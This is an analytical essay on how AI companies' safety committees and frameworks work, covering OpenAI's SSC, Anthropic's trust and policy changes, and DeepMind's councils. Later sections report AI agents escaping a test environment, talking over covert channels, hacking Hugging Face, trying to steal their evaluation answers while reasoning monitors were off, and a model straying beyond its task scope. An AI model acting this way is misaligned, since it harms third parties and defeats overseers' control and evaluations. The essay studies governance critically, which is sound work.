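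The sale strengthened the founders instead. A company owned by the seven co-founders received a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to choose the other three directors. Everyone who bought ordinary shares divides the remaining 49.9 percent. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

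The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. This makes it hard for managers to fill the trust with allies, but also hard for outsiders to replace trustees who do too little. At the time of the filing, one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

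The main weakness in the trust's protection is that others can amend its terms. Under the charter in force before the sale, converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shareholders. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was still unpublished when loops wrote in October 2026.

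Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together could now overrule the trust. Employees receive their own class of shares, which can vote only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. The founders would still need the employees' support, so Amodei could not remove the trust's power alone.

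### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two internal councils. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), the laboratory said that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the laboratory's work on responsibility, co-chaired it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, led the AGI Safety Council, which recommends measures against the risks of very capable AI.

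These councils may do more than advise. Under the February 2025 version of the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework, staff had to prepare a response plan when tests showed that a model was approaching a dangerous capability. One or both councils, or a compliance council at Google, would review and approve the plan.

Senior insiders learn about problems early and can get staff to act quickly. But they also help decide what the company builds, and biologists in the 1970s noticed how easily people excuse the risks of their own experiments. Neither document explains how the councils vote or what happens if Google's leaders disagree with them. No known agreement with a state protects the councils, so Google can presumably reorganize them at any time.

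### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

A California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to committees that have no such agreement. It applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they will make sure staff carry it out. If a company breaks its framework, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

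Suppose a company's framework requires a safety committee to approve every major model before release. If an executive released a model without asking the committee, the company would violate SB 53, even though no law required it to create the committee. SB 53 resembles the grant condition that made the NIH Guidelines binding on universities, except that it also covers companies that take no government money.

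The penalty's small size limits its effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit could still embarrass a company and force it to explain itself in court, which may matter more than the fine.

Companies can also promise less. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is detailed, but in May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found the new document narrower. It left out a commitment to stop developing a model that reached certain critical capabilities, and it mostly covered models released outside the company. It also left out the role of the internal Safety Advisory Group, which the older framework assigned to judge whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards were good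 enough. SB 53 does little for a committee whose role appears only in a document that the company did not publish to comply with the law.

A company can also revise its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not have to ask for comments first, whereas NIH asked for comments before it changed the Guidelines.

**The four questions applied to AI companies**

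| Question | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company submit? | Safety test results before major releases | Notice of certain major actions | Plans for models that approach a dangerous capability |
| Who may refuse? | The SSC | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | The councils, under Google DeepMind's own framework |
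| What does defiance cost? | A possible lawsuit by an attorney general | Directors can lose their seats | An SB 53 penalty, if the published framework requires the councils' approval |
| Who can change or abolish the body? | The nonprofit's board, within limits set by the agreements with the states | Large majorities of stockholders, or the trust and stockholders together | Google |

### What governance researchers recommend

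*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists five choices a company must make: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. The paper offers a range of options instead of a single model. For instance, a board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity, like the Oversight Board that rules on what users may post on Facebook.

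The SSC does well on legal form and binding decisions, but its resources are a greater concern. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreements require the company to provide the people and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree. The SSC could therefore have a good claim to more help than it appears to receive.

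In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett proposes a way to get better information to directors. A team of auditors, independent of senior management, would check whether the company's safety procedures work and report directly to the board. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors. With a similar check, the RAC might have learned of the change that the investigators in Jesse Gelsinger's trial failed to report.

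Auditors employed by the company would still depend on it for their jobs, so they could not replace outside scrutiny. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose how it informs the SSC about safety incidents, when the SSC has halted or delayed a model, and how much staff and money the committee has. The coalition also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would still apply after the company went public, which it was reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner.

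## The view that commercial pressure takes such committees' power away

Critics doubt that a safety committee can keep using its power against its own company, even if it has a legal right to refuse. In their view, ordinary business pressures all discourage the committee from doing so, even when everyone acts in good faith.

The company supplies almost everything the committee needs. Employees run the tests and write the reports that the committee reads, and managers decide how many people work on safety. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, less than ten days before it announced the SSC (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin,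 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The people who oversee the company may also have ties to it. Not For Private Gain noted that two new OpenAI directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Delay also becomes more expensive as a company grows. In 2021 Anthropic had no products, so a month's wait would have cost it little. By August 2026 it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). If holding back a new model cost the company even a tenth of its sales, each week would cost about $125 million, while its rivals kept releasing models.

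Finally, the people who must obey a company's safety rules can usually rewrite them. Managers can therefore change what a committee reviews, or what counts as a reason to refuse, instead of defying it openly.

### Outside reviewers at DeepMind, Google and Axon

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division in February 2016 with a panel of independent reviewers. The division's main product, Streams, was an app that helped hospital staff spot sudden kidney damage. The work was sensitive because DeepMind was handling the records of 1.6 million patients of Britain's National Health Service. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) said the panel could "ask any questions, explore any areas, and reach their own conclusions".

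DeepMind Health's independent reviewers met every three months and published an annual report, but they could not stop a project. In June 2018 they asked the company to be more open about its business model and how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). King, an executive at the company, welcomed their "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (2018).

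Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented the move as a way to bring the app to far more patients. The company then ended the panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the company said the panel had been designed for a British business that was now becoming part of a global one. The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, according to Techzine, which was that the reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed about the panel's access to information, whether its advice was binding, and how independent DeepMind was of Google.

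This case fits the critics' account well. The reviewers were asking about the business model when the business changed, and they had no say in the change. But the case does not show that Google ended the panel to silence it, since a reorganization might have ended it anyway.

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met or opposed anything.

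The council failed because Google's employees did not accept the members Google had picked. Commercial pressure does not explain the failure, because the council had not cost Google any sales. The case does support the narrower point that a company can abolish such a body as easily as it creates one.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more effective board. The company formed an AI ethics board in 2018, and the following year it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, but the vote was only advisory.

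A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing a plan to put Taser drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. The board objected publicly, and Smith paused the project within days. Nine of the 12 members resigned anyway, saying the company had failed to embrace the values they had tried to instill.

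Axon's managers ignored the board's vote on a more cautious version of the idea, but backed down when the dispute became public. The members' reputations gave them some power over the company, but they used up much of it by resigning, which they could do only once.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

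The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they needed OpenAI's staff to keep working. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman.

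Employees also expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. These motives are impossible to separate, but they all led to the same threat to leave. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while Microsoft would have had those employees and a license to much of OpenAI's technology.

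The board gave in after four days. Altman returned, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Toner later said that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board could not rely on its chief executive to tell it what the company was doing, even though it could dismiss him.

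However, a law firm that reviewed the crisis for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also have to accept much more when a board replaces a popular chief executive than when a committee delays one model. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in 2026 that the company had not pushed back when the committee asked for delays.

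### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also weaken its safety rules without overruling anyone. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause the development and release of more capable models if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

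On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer included the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
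- **Slow governments:** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act. Instead, politicians had come to favor competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company:** The strictest security level described by the research organization RAND, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

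Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy. Its openness deserves some credit, since few outsiders might have noticed looser definitions.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the safeguards already in place but moves some stricter ones, such as protecting models from theft by most states, into its recommendations for the industry. It also adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

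*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The next version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its standards without changing the policy.

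Williams and Freund also describe a problem with the old rule that strengthens the critics' case. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had a reason to conclude from unclear evidence that the model had not crossed it. Even a committee that kept its full power to enforce the rule could have received no cases.

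They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Others were harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

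The change did not weaken every internal check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and another senior official normally approve the risk reports. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust can therefore directly refuse approval when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. The board could remove this right, however, because it can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

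### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, which is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It also kept its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company itself plans to handle the most serious risks.

**OpenAI's two safety frameworks**

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
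|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The same weapons plus nuclear and radiological ones, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers major new agents | Covers some, for the risk that they escape oversight |
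| Most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Tests by outsiders | OpenAI will arrange them if it thinks a model warrants them and good testers are available | OpenAI "may" ask for them |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under certain conditions | No such exception |

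The newer document is broader in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It also has no exception for careless rivals. Its main weakness, which Not For Private Gain identified, is that it does little about models OpenAI has not released. The Safety Advisory Group still gives advice under it, but has a smaller role.

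OpenAI (2026) anticipated such concerns by calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and saying that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. On this account, the two documents complement each other, with one setting a legal minimum and the other a higher voluntary standard.

OpenAI soon had to apply the higher standard. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that the large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level.

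The framework thus had some effect, but OpenAI had promised to update it before any model became so capable. *Not For Private Gain* found that the company had not, and was working out the safeguards as it went along. A standard is hard for a committee to enforce while managers are still writing it.

### Do enforceable promises get smaller?

If a company can be fined for breaking its published framework, its lawyers have a reason to limit what the framework promises. OpenAI's two documents support this suspicion. The company's legal department oversees changes to the newer one, and the promise to halt development appears only in the older one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its legal commitments to the state in separate documents from its statements of what it intends to do.

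But companies also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its voluntary policy, not from the document it wrote to comply with the law. It cited rivals and impossible safeguards, not fines.

The evidence therefore suggests that legal penalties affect where companies put their boldest promises, but not that penalties caused companies to drop them. A small enforceable promise may also be more useful to a committee than a large one that managers can withdraw. SB 53 mostly lets each company write its own safeguards. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise little by requiring certain safeguards.

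### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. No one was required to check whether the companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

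They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13.

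The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a thief would need to copy it. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's summary and 23 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one place and full marks in another.

The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To score this promise, the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned this point, although OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores overall.

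These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that kept good security measures secret, perhaps for sensible reasons, got the same zero as one that had none. The scoring could also be generous, since several companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and sound although they made no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behavior, since some might have done the same things anyway.

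The results count against a simple version of the critics' argument. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. So the companies competing hardest to build powerful models disclosed the most about safety, though they probably also had more staff to write reports and faced more public attention. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot verify voluntary promises than that companies routinely break them.

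### The argument against pausing alone

Companies reply that a committee which stops one developer may make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

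The argument is plausible when a rival is close behind and clearly less careful, but weaker when the rival is far behind or the pause is short. Anthropic partly accepts this. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are worse. This promise does not cover a close race with at least one careless company, which is the case people worry about most.

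Every company can also make this argument at the same time. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admits what it is doing and stays more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them. If several developers had such rules, each could lower its safeguards a little in response to the others and still truthfully say that it was more careful than some rival.

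Williams and Freund add that a pause by a leading company would be a believable warning because it would be costly, and that it might push governments to act. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) more sharply accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

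Both companies now say they want joint action. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for agreements among developers combined with government measures to slow the pace when necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic is taking.

### Pauses that companies chose

One of those steps came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and in February it had given up its formal promise to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose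 after the announcement. They should have fallen if commercial pressure worked as simply as the critics suggest.

A share price can rise for many reasons, and investors may change their minds if the pause lasts and rivals gain customers. Still, the reaction shows that shareholders do not always see caution as a loss. They may value a company more if they think it is less likely to cause a disaster or provoke strict regulation. OpenAI's slowdown in August also fits poorly with the view that commercial pressure takes these committees' power away, because the company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

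In both cases, however, the company's leaders publicly supported the delay. Google's council never opposed its company either, so none of these three cases shows what happens when a committee says no and managers want to go ahead. Axon's board and OpenAI's old directors did oppose their managers. Axon's managers overrode the board's vote until doing so became a public embarrassment, and OpenAI's directors lost to their own staff.

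## What AI safety committees have stopped and what they have missed

If a safety committee's legal right to refuse is worth much, the committee should sometimes have used it to stop managers who wanted to go ahead. Such refusals should be rare, or limited to cases where they do the business little harm, if commercial pressure is decisive. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because its directors had to testify in a lawsuit in May 2026 and its AI agents broke into another company's systems two months later.

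### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's directors heard about this from an employee, not from Altman.

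Hagey also describes a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought this version did not need the board's review. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

Altman's honesty became an issue in 2026, when a court heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer told Altman that Murati and two former directors had accused him of dishonesty, including about safety processes, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, and spoke of a breakdown of trust. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whose account was right.

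The Deployment Safety Board did not refuse anything in either case. Microsoft went ahead in India without the board, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the board had to be consulted. A right to approve releases has little force if the people who want a release can decide that it needs no approval.

### The two delays

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified for OpenAI on May 12. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which also caused delays, and that the company had not pushed back.

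Kolter's sworn testimony is the best available evidence that the SSC does more than give advice. The delays caused by requests for data are as interesting as the formal ones, because a committee that won't finish its review until it has seen certain test results can hold up a release without rejecting it.

But Kolter was also a director testifying for the defense, in a case where OpenAI wanted to show that it took safety seriously. KTVU reports that he told the court OpenAI had not, in his experience, put profit ahead of safety. He did not publicly identify the two models or explain what worried the committee. It is also unknown whether the delays were closer to two days, which would cost OpenAI very little, or two months, which might let a rival take its customers.

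The lack of pushback is therefore hard to interpret. Managers may have respected the committee's authority, they may have agreed that the models were not ready, or the committee may have asked only for delays it expected to get. Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC does sometimes slow things down, but it does not include a case in which managers objected and lost.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

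On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models. In an August 4 letter to the company, the attorneys general of 15 states said the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their own safety evaluation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

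About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied several of its private code repositories, and gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to Not For Private Gain, which reconstructs the sequence of events from company statements and press reports.

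**Warning signs before the July 2026 attack**

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start using an unauthorized message board. A team notices but does not understand what it means |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a hacking test, but advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the message board |
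| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. At about this time the agents find another way to communicate |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a technical report and an outside investigation. The company acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. According to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the behavior.

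### What the SSC knew

OpenAI has not said when the SSC learned of any of these events. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the agents' earlier escapes.

The committee's role after the attack is slightly clearer. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, a spokesperson also said outside advisers would take part and the company would publish the results. OpenAI published them, but it has not explained what the SSC asked the investigators to look into or what the committee did with their answers.

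The SSC could hardly have stopped the attack once it began, because OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until Hugging Face reported the break-in. The earlier warning signs matter more. By July 4 the agents had crashed a server, and some employees had already connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests. Someone then decided to restart the tests. An independent safety committee would be especially useful at such a moment, because the people running the tests wanted to finish them.

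If nobody told the SSC, its failure resembles the RAC's, which was not told about hundreds of adverse events in gene therapy trials. The remedy would be to require staff to report certain incidents to the committee immediately. If the SSC knew and let the tests continue, the problem would be its judgment or its willingness to use its power, and better reporting would not have helped.

The SSC may also have doubted that it could stop the tests, since its clearest right is to halt releases and these models were still inside the company. But it could at least have demanded an explanation.

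### The release of Astra

The SSC had a chance to use its clearest power on Astra, just after the company's most serious accident. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company planned a broad release but would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra within days of the announcement.

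According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the news site TechCrunch, the SSC has the final say on such releases. The committee must therefore have approved Astra or chosen not to stop it. It may have insisted on the limited access, or managers may have proposed it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's response.

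OpenAI may also have released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about the missing assessments, and *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's view that this may have broken California law. If the group is right about the missing assessments, either the SSC saw evidence that the public did not, or it let the release go ahead without that evidence.

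Paul Christiano joined the SSC on September 9, after Astra's release, so he was not a member when the committee considered it. In a footnote to his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, numbers he called subjective. He also wrote that he was encouraged that the other members took the issues seriously.

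On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

Withholding a finished model is expensive, so this decision could support the SSC's defenders. But OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice, and it is not clear whether the committee refused the model, threatened to refuse it, or agreed with managers who had already decided. Caution may also have been good for business at the time, because several states were asking questions about the July attack and another agent that ignored its limits could have done the company a lot of damage.

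### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain published its criticism of the SSC in September, before Christiano's appointment. The coalition opposed the restructuring and was not neutral, but it concluded that OpenAI was complying with the SSC's right to halt releases, because Kolter had testified that the committee had used its authority. It was less sure that OpenAI was giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources.

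OpenAI's nonprofit did not announce its first full-time hires until March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The coalition Not For Private Gain found that these hires worked on grants and general operations. The nonprofit still had no chief executive. The coalition also objected to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

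Taylor was answering a question about who does safety research, and it makes sense for the company to do most of that work. But the nonprofit's most important remaining duty is to check how the company does it. No part-time director could have read the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The SSC needs someone to tell it which of them matter, and if it has no staff of its own, that person works for the managers the SSC oversees.

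Dedicated staff would not have guaranteed a better result in July. OpenAI's full-time employees noticed the message board but did not understand it, and a few SSC analysts might have done the same. Still, the analysts would have had no deadline for the tests, and they could have asked why OpenAI was resuming them three days after a crash.

The coalition also objected to the overlap between the two boards. Even after Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sat on both. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum and says the SSC "technically exists on paper".

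That last judgment is too harsh, since the committee has delayed models. Not For Private Gain is more convincing on the directors' outside interests. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, had a personal stake in Cerebras, a company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. He also runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Nobody has shown that these interests influenced his decisions, but a committee member whose business depends on OpenAI's models has a reason to want new ones soon.

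### OpenAI's answer and California's lawsuit

OpenAI argues that it has responded openly to a problem the whole industry shares. Models made by Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain considers those incidents less serious. OpenAI has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power, an increase that a company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to accept.

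On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and its nonprofit, asking a court to change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from risky practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

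California's complaint against the nonprofit includes a sentence from Christiano's statement about the risk of losing control, and attributes it to "current and former employees" of OpenAI. When California sued, Christiano had just joined the nonprofit's board and was the SSC's newest member.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on Bonta's claims, so they are still allegations. But as attorney general, Bonta is one of the two officials who are supposed to make sure the SSC can do its job. If he cannot get a full list of incidents even with a subpoena, the committee may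 not have one either.

### Outside reviewers without a veto

Outsiders can also examine what went wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents in the July attack behaved, reasoned and worked together. They published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own account.

Neither group could force OpenAI to change its tests or hold back Astra, which came out in early September. Their work also did not settle what the SSC knew. Not For Private Gain drew on that work the same month but could not establish what part the committee had played.

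On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the findings. The assessors could give the SSC the independent information it seems to lack if they can report to the committee directly, but they still need OpenAI's permission to work inside the company.

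### What OpenAI could disclose

OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. The report would be an obvious place to explain what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has done. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The coalition has asked for information on eight subjects, including whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Only a few facts are needed to test whether the committee has real power:

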